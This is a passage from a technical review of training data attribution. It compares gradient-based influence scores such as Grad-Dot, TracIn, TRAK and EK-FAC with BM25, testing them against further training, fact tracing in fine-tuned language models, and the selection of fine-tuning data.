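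The linear datamodeling score is also a problem for someone studying one particular trained model, because it usually compares predictions with the average behaviour of newly trained models, which don't include that one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, conclude that the score can't evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint. They also found that attribution scores from completely untrained networks are still informative on a range of tasks. Some of a method's accuracy may therefore come from similarities in the data that any network of the same design would pick up, regardless of what the trained model has learned.

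## Predicting the effect of further training

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can't repeat the training run to find out what an example contributed. Wei and colleagues call this the final-model-only setting. That person can still train the model a little more and see how sensitive it is to the example. This test is the most favourable to Grad-Dot, which estimates the effect of one such training step.

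### Training on, with and without one example

The procedure starts with two copies of the final model. One copy continues training on the full dataset and the other on the dataset without example z. The measured effect of z is the difference between the two copies' losses on the query.

The effect of leaving out an example z should be measured by comparing a copy of the model trained further without z to a copy trained further on all the data, rather than to the original model. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so a few more epochs change the query's loss even if no example is left out. Suppose the loss is 0.300 in the final model, 0.280 after further training on all the data, and 0.283 after further training without z. Leaving out z raised the loss by 0.003, but a comparison with the final model would make it seem to have lowered the loss by 0.017, because that comparison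 includes the effect of the further training.

Training is also random, mainly because it shuffles the examples every epoch, so Wei and colleagues average the results over many random seeds.

Further training and retraining give the same answer for some older kinds of model, such as regularised logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the two standards can give different answers for the same example.

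### Deriving the score from further training

Let R be the total training loss, θ the final parameters and Δ the change that further training makes to them. To first order,

R(θ + Δ) ≈ R(θ) + ∇R(θ) · Δ

This approximation has no minimum, since a longer step downhill always looks better. Wei and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)‖Δ‖², which keeps the parameters close to where they started, as a short period of training would. The sum is lowest where its gradient, ∇R(θ) + λΔ, is zero, and this gives the step with the full dataset:

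Δ(with z) = −∇R(θ)/λ

Leaving out z removes its gradient from the total:

Δ(without z) = −(∇R(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ, z))/λ

If we subtract the first step from the second, ∇R(θ) cancels and only ∇ℓ(θ, z)/λ is left. Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this shift in the parameters into a change in the query's loss:

loss without z − loss with z ≈ ∇ℓ(θ, q) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)/λ

The right-hand side is Grad-Dot divided by λ, which is the same for every example and so doesn't affect the ranking. Here 1/λ takes the place of the step size in the one-step argument. Because of the cancellation, the model doesn't have to be at a minimum, which the standard influence function requires. The cancellation also means that the score needs only the gradients of z and the query, even though the procedure it approximates needs the whole training set.

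Keeping the second-order term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, brings in the Hessian H. The step with the full dataset becomes −(H + λI)⁻¹∇R(θ), where I is the identity matrix. If z loses a small part of its weight, the step shifts in proportion to

(H + λI)⁻¹ [∇ℓ(θ, z) + ∇²ℓ(θ, z) Δ(with z)]

The bracket is roughly the gradient z would have after further training on the full dataset. If the model is close to a minimum, Δ(with z) is close to zero and the second term disappears, leaving the usual influence function with λ as its damping constant. Researchers usually add damping just to make the Hessian invertible, but here it limits how far the parameters may move. When λ is much larger than the curvatures in H, the inverse is close to I/λ and the formula reduces to Grad-Dot.

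Existing methods leave out the second term in the bracket. Wei and colleagues also leave it out of their tests, but they suggest it as a starting point for better methods, since final models often aren't at a minimum.

Neither derivation divides by the length of the training gradient, so neither explains why Grad-Cos succeeds at retrieving examples of the right class.

### Six datasets and a hundred seeds

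Wei and colleagues tested the approximations on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 and on SST-2, the film-review task. In two of the tabular datasets, the network predicts a number, either the strength of concrete or the energy efficiency of a building. The other two are classification tasks. One uses credit-scoring data from the company FICO, and the other, Folktables, uses census data to predict whether a person in Massachusetts earns more than $50,000.

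| Data | Model | Training examples left out, one at a time | Longest further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Energy | Small network with two hidden layers | 100 | 500 epochs |
| FICO | Same | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables | Same | 100 | 25 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 | BERT, fine-tuned | 50 | 1 epoch |

The left-out examples were chosen at random, with 100 random seeds used for each. The queries were 100 random test examples, or the whole test set for Concrete and Energy. In the main experiments, further training used the same optimiser as the original run, at a tenth of the learning rate.

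Leaving out an example normally removes it from only one batch per epoch, at a random point. To make the effect depend less on that point, Wei and colleagues kept the batches unchanged and subtracted 1/n of the example's loss from every batch's loss, where n is the number of training examples. Over an epoch, this roughly cancels the example's weight.

For each query, they compared a method's 50 or 100 scores with the measured effects using cosine similarity, which ignores the overall scale of the scores but depends on their signs and relative sizes. (Grad-Cos also uses a cosine, but between gradients.) Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, gave similar results.

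The standard takes far too much compute for everyday use. One run of further training with BERT took about 12 minutes, so running 50 examples with 100 seeds each took about 1,000 GPU-hours. Grad-Dot needs 150 gradients to score the same 50 examples against 100 queries.

### A good start that fades

Grad-Dot's similarity to the measured effects was among the highest of any method at the start of further training, but then fell. Grad-Dot generally did better than Grad-Cos, as expected from the derivation, although the two were almost indistinguishable on Concrete. Two influence functions, which approximate the inverse Hessian iteratively, had a steadier similarity that sometimes rose with more training but never reached Grad-Dot's peak within the lengths tested.

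The earlier example with one steep and one flat direction shows how this can happen. Example X affected the query only through the steep direction and Y only through the flat one, and Grad-Dot scored them 0.5 and 0.1. Applying Bae and colleagues' formula to further training of different lengths gives the true effects, and the table shows the cosine similarity between those effects and each method's two scores:

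| Learning rate × number of further steps | Grad-Dot | Influence function, damping 0.1 | Influence function, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot's agreement falls as training continues because Y's effect keeps growing after X's has levelled off. Damping sets the length of training at which the influence function works best. Wei and colleagues mention damping as a way to combine an early peak with a slower decline.

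In the toy model, the influence function without damping eventually becomes exact because the curvature is constant. In a real network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the practical methods only approximate the Hessian. This may be why those methods never matched Grad-Dot's early results.

The speed of the decline varied between datasets. Wei and colleagues suggest that the speed may depend on how far the final model is from a minimum, since a more distant model moves further and leaves the region where the first-order approximation holds. The patterns were broadly the same when they continued training the tabular models with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, except that on Folktables, Grad-Dot peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start.

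Averaging the measured effects over more seeds also brought them closer to the predictions on every dataset, with 10 or 20 seeds giving most of the improvement. A single run of further training is therefore a noisy test of the predictions, and a researcher who used only one would probably underrate Grad-Dot.

### Photographs and film reviews

Agreement was much weaker outside the tabular datasets. The best cosine similarity was roughly 0.8 on the two tabular regression datasets and above 0.9 on the two tabular classification datasets, but only about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on SST-2. The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the measured effects' sum of squares that the scores account for when optimally rescaled. This share is 81% at a similarity of 0.9, 25% at 0.5, and 16% at 0.4.

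Wei and colleagues looked for the reason in the distribution of the measured effects. On the two tabular classification datasets, the effects were roughly symmetric, with clearly positive and clearly negative values. On CIFAR-10, they had a heavy positive tail and almost no negative values, and Grad-Cos scores matched this distribution more closely than Grad-Dot scores did. On SST-2, nearly all the effects were close to zero, apart from one or two at each end. These patterns don't explain the difficulty, and Wei and colleagues leave its cause open.

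For almost every SST-2 query, the same two of the 50 training texts had the largest measured effects: "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", a negative judgement that contains a usually positive word, and "a fresh infusion". Wei and colleagues infer that these texts mattered for learning to judge sentiment in general. Because this repetition appeared in actual training runs, it can reflect real effects even when Grad-Dot returns the same few examples for every query, a pattern usually suspected to come from long gradients distorting the ranking. Removing the repetition here would make a ranking less accurate about the model's sensitivity, though it might make the ranking more useful as an explanation.

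### An influence function that behaves like Grad-Dot

Wei and colleagues also tested DataInf, a 2024 method that makes influence functions practical to compute for fine-tuned language models. It is designed to correct for curvature, but its scores were nearly the same as Grad-Dot's, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95. Their agreement with the measured effects also declined in the same way during further training, though it was generally slightly better than Grad-Dot's.

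The resemblance comes from a shortcut in the method. DataInf approximates the Hessian by averaging a simple matrix, gᵢgᵢᵀ, over the training examples, where gᵢ is the loss gradient of example i. The influence function needs the inverse of this average plus damping. DataInf instead inverts each example's damped matrix separately and then averages the inverses, which requires only dot products. For a single layer, the result is

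(1/λ) [g_q · g_z − average over i of (g_q · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g_z)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

The first term in the bracket is Grad-Dot for that layer. The second corrects for curvature, and the results suggest it is small.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1,000 training examples have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and that the curvature along each gradient is nine times the damping constant. The true inverse gives each of these directions a tenth of the weight of a flat direction. DataInf instead averages 1,000 inverses, one per example, and only one of them reduces the weight of any given direction, so the average reduces it by no more than 0.1%. If all the gradients were identical, DataInf's average would equal the true inverse. DataInf therefore corrects mainly for directions that many examples share, and a researcher who compares it with Grad-Dot may learn little about whether curvature matters.

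### A standard made of small steps

One objection to these results is that the test favours Grad-Dot, because the score comes from a first-order approximation to a small amount of further training, which is also what the test uses as its standard. With plain gradient descent and small enough steps, close agreement at the start is mathematically guaranteed, so it doesn't show how the model learned.

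This argument is mostly right about the starting point, so the high early similarity on the tabular datasets is best read as a check that the approximation works. But the argument doesn't explain the low agreement on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, where the test had the same built-in advantage, and no one could have known in advance how quickly the agreement would fade.

Wei and colleagues write that, among the gradient methods, only Grad-Dot and its close relatives could be called similar to further training, and only when that training is short. They add that even this similarity may not hold on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. They also don't know how much further training to use, since the effect of one example may be too small to measure after too little, and too much moves the parameters so far that the result no longer describes the original model.

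They tested the standard on a practical task. They flipped the labels of 20% of the examples being tested, trained for one more epoch, and checked how well the measured effects separated flipped labels from correct ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.995 on SST-2, 0.76 on FICO and 0.63 on Folktables, where 0.5 is chance. So further training can detect mislabeled examples, although only weakly on Folktables.

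On Concrete and Energy, the best methods reached a correlation of about 0.8 with the effects of further training, but the gradient-based scores were almost uncorrelated with the effects of leaving out one example and training from scratch. Noise between training runs makes those retraining effects hard to measure, which may partly explain the low correlation.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that influence scores of this kind should be tested against short training rather than full retraining. They reason that two almost identical training runs drift apart, so no such score can be expected to predict the effect of more than a limited number of steps.

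Take two runs that see the same batches in the same order, except that one gives an example slightly more weight, ε. At first their gradients differ only by an amount proportional to ε. Once the parameters differ, however, the gradients also differ because the runs are computing them at different places, and this adds to the gap at every later step. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap after learning rates that add up to S:

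gap ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

C bounds the direct effect of the extra weight, and A bounds how fast the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The factor in brackets is about 8 when AS = 1 and about 400 when AS = 3. An influence score relies on the shift staying small and proportional to ε, so it fails once the exponential term dominates.

When Schioppa and colleagues gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT and a ResNet, the gap grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The upper limit alone would not have shown this, since the real gap could have stayed far below it.

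They also measured how well the scores predicted changes in loss. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and recorded the loss on 16 test examples, repeating this with nine different selections. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. Adjusting TracIn's gradients to match BERT's Adam optimiser made its predictions worse, although in theory it should have improved them.

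These experiments fixed the batch order, so random shuffling can't explain the decline. The decline also affected Hessian-based scores, whereas Wei and colleagues found some influence functions that held steady. Averaging over 100 seeds may explain the difference, because it can cancel part of the drift that dominates any single pair of runs.

A short test also suits anyone who intends to take only a few steps. To correct a model's wrong predictions, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported each wrong answer, changed their labels to the right answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On SST-2 this worked much better than relabelling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was only 2% higher than with random examples, which fits the ResNet's weaker correlations.

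The choice of standard matters a great deal, though, when the goal is to explain where a behaviour came from. The handwritten zeros that taught a network to label zeros as airplanes would have tiny effects under this standard. Grad-Dot would also give them small scores, so neither measure would identify them as the cause.

### One real step on a large language model

The theory's firmest prediction is about a single training step, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tests directly. The researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter model to complete 5,415 factual statements. For each statement, they ranked a large collection of texts and took the top ten. They trained the final model for one step on each of the ten, starting again from the final model each time, and measured how much the probability of the correct completion rose. They ran the test separately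 on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and on C4, the 365 million web passages on which the model had trained.

| Ranking method | Average rise in probability, Wikipedia sentences | Average rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.65% | 1.95% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.41% | 0.83% |

On C4, both gradient methods also rescaled each parameter's gradient as the optimiser does. The dot product should have done best on this test, but it did worse than a keyword search. The researchers call the benefit of normalisation somewhat surprising in theory, because the test does not penalise a text for changing the whole model. They conclude that scaling the gradients removes noise. Without this scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients.

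The optimiser may be part of the reason. The model was trained with Adafactor, which in its standard form shrinks unusually large updates. If every step had the same length, the drop in the query's loss would be proportional to the cosine, and Grad-Cos would be the correct one-step score.

Errors in the scores could also produce this result, even if the optimiser had no effect. The researchers compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which gives a typical error in the cosine of about 0.004. Among 365 million passages, the largest error would be about 0.023. Because the dot product grows with gradient length, a passage whose gradient is 40 times as long as a good match's could score 0.92 by chance, more than the 0.9 the match would score with a cosine of 0.9.

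Wei and colleagues' tests would rarely include a passage with an extremely long gradient. If one training example in a thousand had such a gradient, a random sample of 50 would include one only about 5% of the time, whereas C4 would contain 365,000 of them. Grad-Dot can therefore give most examples reasonable scores and still put the wrong ones at the top of a very long list. This makes the dot product a sensible way to estimate the effect of a few more steps on a given example, but a poor way to search a whole corpus for the example with the largest effect.

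*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* uses a version of this one-step test that puts all the top-ranked examples in a single batch, and describes it as a measure of their direct, causal impact. The test measures the causal effect of a new training step on those examples, not the effect they had in the original run.

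## Tracing invented facts in a language model

Researchers can test whether a score finds the documents that taught a model a fact only if they know for certain which documents those are. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about functions and rules they had invented. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

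### Constant functions and sorting rules

In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. The function f2, for instance, always returns v2, and both names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Another language model wrote the documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and in styles such as a tutorial, a test suite or a cheat sheet. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", and the answer is the single token v2. No document contains the phrase "the output of" or any input used in the queries, so the model can't answer by completing a memorised sentence.

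A harder version adds one distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". This line has the wording and answer of a query about f2 but describes another function, so it gives no evidence about f2.

In the other task, a depot sends items to a Cedar queue or a Birch queue. Each category of item has four properties, one of which decides the queue. Luggage with a red strap, for example, goes to Birch. The queries use nouns that appear in no document, such as "valise" where the documents have "suitcase", and combinations of properties that appear in no document, so the model must apply the rule. This task has no distractors.

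The main experiments use 50 facts, 200 queries and up to 50 documents per fact. The models learned the facts. Without distractors, they answered every test question about the functions correctly once each function had at least five documents. With distractors, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%, depending on the number of documents. For the routing rules, it rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

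### Most source documents go unfound

If N documents state a fact, Recall@N is the share of them that a method places in the first N positions of its ranking. A method that puts four of a fact's ten documents in its top ten scores 0.4. Random order scores about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors, which double the number of documents to rank. The table shows averages over the different values of N:

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
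|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TracIn, eight checkpoints | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per document | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per document | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot's ranking is also poor below the top places. On the functions without distractors, it ranks a random source document above a random other document only 46% of the time, and with distractors this falls to 39%.

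BM25 is a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. For each query word in a document, it adds a weight to the document's score, with larger weights for rarer words. Each repetition of a word adds less, and the formula corrects for document length. The token f2 appears only in the documents about f2, so BM25 finds them easily. The routing documents likewise share their property words with the queries. The text therefore contains the information that links a query to its sources, and the gradient methods miss most of it.

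Yu and colleagues report that attribution gets worse as more documents state the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rises from one to fifty, recall on the functions falls from 0.88 to 0.07 for the smaller version of TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, but it rises from 0.01 to 0.11 for Grad-Dot. The length of training complicates this comparison, because without distractors every model trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes over a fact's only document but four over each of fifty. Grad-Dot may do worst with one document because the model has memorised it most thoroughly.

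### Tokens that the model already expects

The low-loss penalty, which pushes well-fitted examples down the ranking, also operates inside a document. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its usual training loss for a token, the cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that it gave the correct token. The log-odds of that token are f = log(p/(1 − p)). As in TRAK's formula for whole examples, the two gradients differ by a factor of 1 − p:

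∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−f)

A token predicted with probability 0.99 contributes only 1% of its log-odds gradient to the document's gradient, and one predicted with probability 0.5 contributes half. After a document has repeated a few times that f2 returns v2, the model can easily predict the next v2. The tokens that state the fact then contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient, which comes mostly from less predictable tokens.

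Yu and colleagues drop the factor 1 − p and use the log-odds gradient for every training token. The length of this gradient, measured at the model's outputs, is between 1 and about 1.41 however confident the model is. The choice of loss for the query doesn't affect Grad-Dot's ranking, because the answer is a single token and its factor multiplies every document's score equally.

TRAK applies a single such factor to each document, one minus the document's average token probability, and this ruins its ranking when there are distractors. The factor is 0.007 to 0.009 for the source documents, which the model has nearly memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. The distractors are probably harder to predict because each one names an arbitrary function and number. Without the factor, the larger version of TRAK improves from 0.00 to 0.40.

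*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* had also tried log-odds gradients, but multiplied the factor back in for each token. This largely undoes the switch, so it isn't surprising that the results barely changed.

### A few telling words in a long document

The second problem is that Grad-Dot's score is a mean over a document's tokens, because the usual loss is. In a document of 240 tokens, only a handful may state the fact. Yu and colleagues score each token separately and average only the ten highest scores. A token's score doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activations at each position also carry information from earlier text.

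A hypothetical example shows why one correction may not be enough. A source document has 240 tokens, six of which state the answer. Those six each have a log-odds score of 1 and a probability of 0.99, and the rest score 0. A distractor has 12 tokens. Two of them each have a log-odds score of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5, and the rest score 0.

| Scoring rule | Source document | Distractor | Ranked first |
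|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, mean of all tokens | 0.00025 | 0.017 | Distractor |
| Cross-entropy, mean of top ten | 0.006 | 0.02 | Distractor |
| Log-odds, mean of all tokens | 0.025 | 0.033 | Distractor |
| Log-odds, mean of top ten | 0.6 | 0.04 | Source document |

Adding up the log-odds scores without dividing by length would also put the source document first, by 6 to 0.4. This matches the experiments with distractors, where Grad-Dot's average recall with log-odds gradients is 0.05 for the mean over all tokens, 0.85 for the sum and 0.99 for the top ten. The real distractors are about 12 tokens long and the documents about 240, so the mean gives each distractor token about 20 times as much weight as each document token. What Yu and colleagues call dilution is therefore largely a bias towards short documents in this setting, and not dividing by length removes most of it.

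### What the two corrections recover

The most striking result comes from one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Grad-Dot's recall there rises from 0.01 to 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, to 0.35 with only log-odds gradients, and to 1.00 with both. The averages over N show that the two corrections matter to different degrees in different tasks:

| Setting | Usual Grad-Dot | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
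|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with distractors, N = 50 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Functions, average | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, average | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Routing rules, average | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The loss accounts for almost all of the failure on the functions when there are no distractors, but both corrections are needed when there are. Across all three settings and all dataset sizes, Grad-Dot gains an average of 72 percentage points, the most of the six methods that the researchers corrected in both ways. That average combines near-perfect results on the functions with a much smaller gain on the routing rules.

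With cross-entropy gradients, the names of items had the highest token scores in one routing document, which ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. The routing task probably stays hard because every document in it mentions Cedar and Birch, so the answer alone can't distinguish one rule's documents from another's.

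Scaling gradients to length one does not solve either problem, because it multiplies the gradients of all the tokens in a document by the same number. Grad-Cos with log-odds gradients reaches 0.99 on the plain functions but only 0.44 with distractors.

Using only the final model explains little of Grad-Dot's failure on the functions. With the usual loss, TracIn's eight checkpoints give it a modest advantage there. After both corrections, a compressed version of TracIn, also with eight checkpoints, scores 1.00, 0.99 and 0.32 on the three tasks, almost exactly the same as Grad-Dot. The final model's gradients evidently contained enough information to identify nearly all the function documents, and most of Grad-Dot's failure on them came from the loss and the averaging. Curvature still helps on the routing rules, where EK-FAC reaches 0.55 with both corrections.

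The usual ranking may still fairly measure the model's present sensitivity. A distractor has the query's format and ends in the right answer, so one more training step on it might raise that answer's probability more than a step on a memorised document would. Removing the factor 1 − p makes it easier to find a fact's source, but the corrected score no longer estimates the effect of such a step, because a token with probability 0.99 has a small gradient.

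### Removing the top-ranked documents

Yu and colleagues also tested the corrections on real facts by retraining. They used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark built from Wikipedia abstracts and introduced in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022). Each of its roughly 1.56 million training examples is a sentence with a blank to fill in, annotated with the facts it states.

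The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples that it ranked highest for these facts, which is 0.7% of the training data. They then trained again from the pretrained model with eight random seeds. Models retrained without any removal answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and the table shows how far accuracy fell below that:

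| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Share of the fact-stating examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, usual | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, both corrections | 23 | 18% |
| EK-FAC, usual | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, both corrections | 46 | 28% |
| TRAK, usual | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, without the multiplier | 40 | 24% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All examples annotated as stating the facts | 9 | 100% |

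Grad-Dot's drop more than triples, and nearly all of the increase comes from changing the loss. Log-odds gradients alone raise the drop to 22 points, while taking only the top ten tokens raises it to 12. EK-FAC in its usual form still causes a larger drop than the corrected Grad-Dot, so Grad-Dot's lack of a curvature correction remains a serious weakness on real facts.

Accuracy on a fact seems to depend on more than the examples that state it. In the last row, removing every example that states one of the facts lowers accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the corrected Grad-Dot's selection, which contains 18% of those examples, lowers it by 23. This is partly because the gradient rankings also find examples that teach the model how to answer a type of question. After the corrected Grad-Dot's removals, accuracy on other facts of the same types, such as other people's birthplaces, fell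 by 8 points, so about a third of the 23-point drop may reflect a more general loss. BM25 finds most of the sentences that state the facts, but the retrained model can often answer correctly without them.

### Why keyword search won earlier tests

Earlier fact-tracing studies mostly scored methods on how well they found text that states a fact. They often used the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first correct document. It is 1 if the first correct document is always ranked first and 0.5 if it is always ranked second.

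On FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues measured scores of 0.78 for BM25 and 0.49 for TracIn with unit-length gradients from fine-tuning checkpoints. TracIn scored lower even though the test favoured it by having it rank only a small set of candidates that included all the correct ones. Using one checkpoint instead of three made almost no difference, with scores between 0.47 and 0.49. This fits the finding on invented facts, where missing checkpoints were also not the main problem.

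TracIn scored higher, at 0.62, when it used checkpoints from pretraining, even though these predate the fine-tuning on the sentences being ranked. Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to what they call saturation. If a model has already learned a fact when fine-tuning begins, its gradients for that fact stay near zero, so a method that uses only checkpoints from fine-tuning has little signal to measure.

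They also built a set of invented facts about numbered entities, and wrote the names in several forms, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", to reduce word overlap. On this set, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Gradient methods had done poorly on the invented functions, but the loss in this test covered only the blanked-out names, so it did not average over long stretches of irrelevant text. TracIn also had only a few hundred candidates to rank, as before.

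The size of the search makes a large difference. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, published at a conference in 2025, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 with all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. In the larger searches, BM25 found fact-stating text much more reliably than any gradient method did:

| Method | Wikipedia sentences | C4 web passages |
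|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| TrackStar, the paper's own method | 0.365 | 0.338 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.687 |

TrackStar adds corrections for curvature and the optimiser to the cosine. Its top ten Wikipedia sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average after one training step, compared with 0.52% for sentences annotated as stating the fact. So here, too, the text that states a fact isn't necessarily the text that most affects the answer. For example, when asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model answered Dutch, and TrackStar's top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. BM25's better results are therefore good evidence that it finds supporting text, but weaker evidence that it finds the text that changed the model.

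BM25 also depends on the query and the document sharing words. *FASTTRACK* (2024) paraphrased the FTRACE-TREX queries, and BM25's precision and recall both fell by a wide margin. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider earlier tests biased towards matching words, so their benchmark for attribution in language models, *DATE-LM*, uses paraphrases to break the overlap. Yu and colleagues report that BM25 trails influence functions on that benchmark. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, takes a similar approach with 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles designed to make word matching less useful.

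The invented functions and rules still allow such shortcuts, so tests on them can't show that corrected gradients are worth the extra computing time. For 500 documents, TracIn took about three hours on an A100 GPU, while BM25 took about five seconds on an ordinary processor. BM25 also had an accuracy of 1.00 on the routing rules, compared with 0.31 for the corrected Grad-Dot.

The log-odds correction may help less with pretraining data. Yu and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned on a single task, with between 4 and 200 passes over each document. These models also lost much of their general knowledge. Three of them scored between 20% and 34% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 49.5% for the original model. One minus the average token probability was below 0.01 for the source documents in the distractor setting, but between 0.6 and 1.0 for the candidate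 texts with the 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4. A model that has memorised so little of its training data predicts fewer tokens confidently, so the correction has fewer to restore, although these may still include the tokens that state a common fact.

Choosing how many tokens to keep is also difficult. Ten worked well for the functions, but the best number was larger for the routing rules, and someone tracing a real answer has no list of true sources to tune the number on. The answers in the invented tasks were also all single tokens. A longer answer creates the same problem in the query, because the query's gradient then combines many tokens and only some of them may express the fact.

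## Choosing and screening fine-tuning data by gradient similarity

A score can be less accurate for choosing fine-tuning data than for tracing a fact. Someone with a few hundred thousand candidate examples wants to find a few thousand that will help with a task, or to remove those that would do harm, and can tolerate some mistakes in either list. Gradient similarity has become popular for this, but most of the methods are variants of Grad-Dot. They often use gradients from a model other than the final one, and many scale the gradients to length one.

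### How LESS picks examples

In *LESS*, the best-known method, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) searched a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for those that would most improve a model on a target task, given only a few examples of that task. Their targets were MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH (a set of reasoning problems). For TydiQA, they had only nine target examples.

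The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient for the added parameters, rescale it as the Adam optimiser would, and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
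3. Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as one language in TydiQA.
4. Take the cosine between each candidate and each subtask's average, weight it by the learning rate, and add up the four checkpoints. A candidate's final score is its highest score on any subtask.
5. Fine-tune a model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

Computing the score requires checkpoints from training on the selected data, which don't exist before the data is selected. LESS gets around this by using a model partly trained in a warm-up. It also normalises the gradients.

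Xia and colleagues also tried several variations with Llama-2-7B:

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| LESS, four warm-up checkpoints | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| LESS, one warm-up checkpoint | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| LESS with a dot product instead of the cosine | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 |
| Gradients from the base model, no warm-up | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
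| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

With the dot product, the average gain over random selection disappears. An answer's gradient is the mean of its token gradients, which partly cancel, so short answers tend to have larger gradients and are more likely to be selected. For BBH, the answers selected by dot product averaged 19 tokens, compared with 101 for cosine and 105 for random selection. Training only on very short answers gives a model few examples of written-out reasoning.

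Gradients from the base model also did barely better than random selection. Their lack of Adam's rescaling probably isn't the reason, because with a warm-up on the whole pool, plain gradients averaged 49.7 and Adam-adjusted ones 50.5. The warm-up can also be too short. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), gradient-based selection did worse than random selection when the warm-up used only 0.5% of the data.

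### Mixed results against random selection

Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test in their benchmark, DATE-LM, with a newer model and data pool. They selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Both gradient methods used normalised gradients from a single warm-up checkpoint. This part of the benchmark didn't include Grad-Dot. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

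| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Similarity of hidden states (RDS+) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

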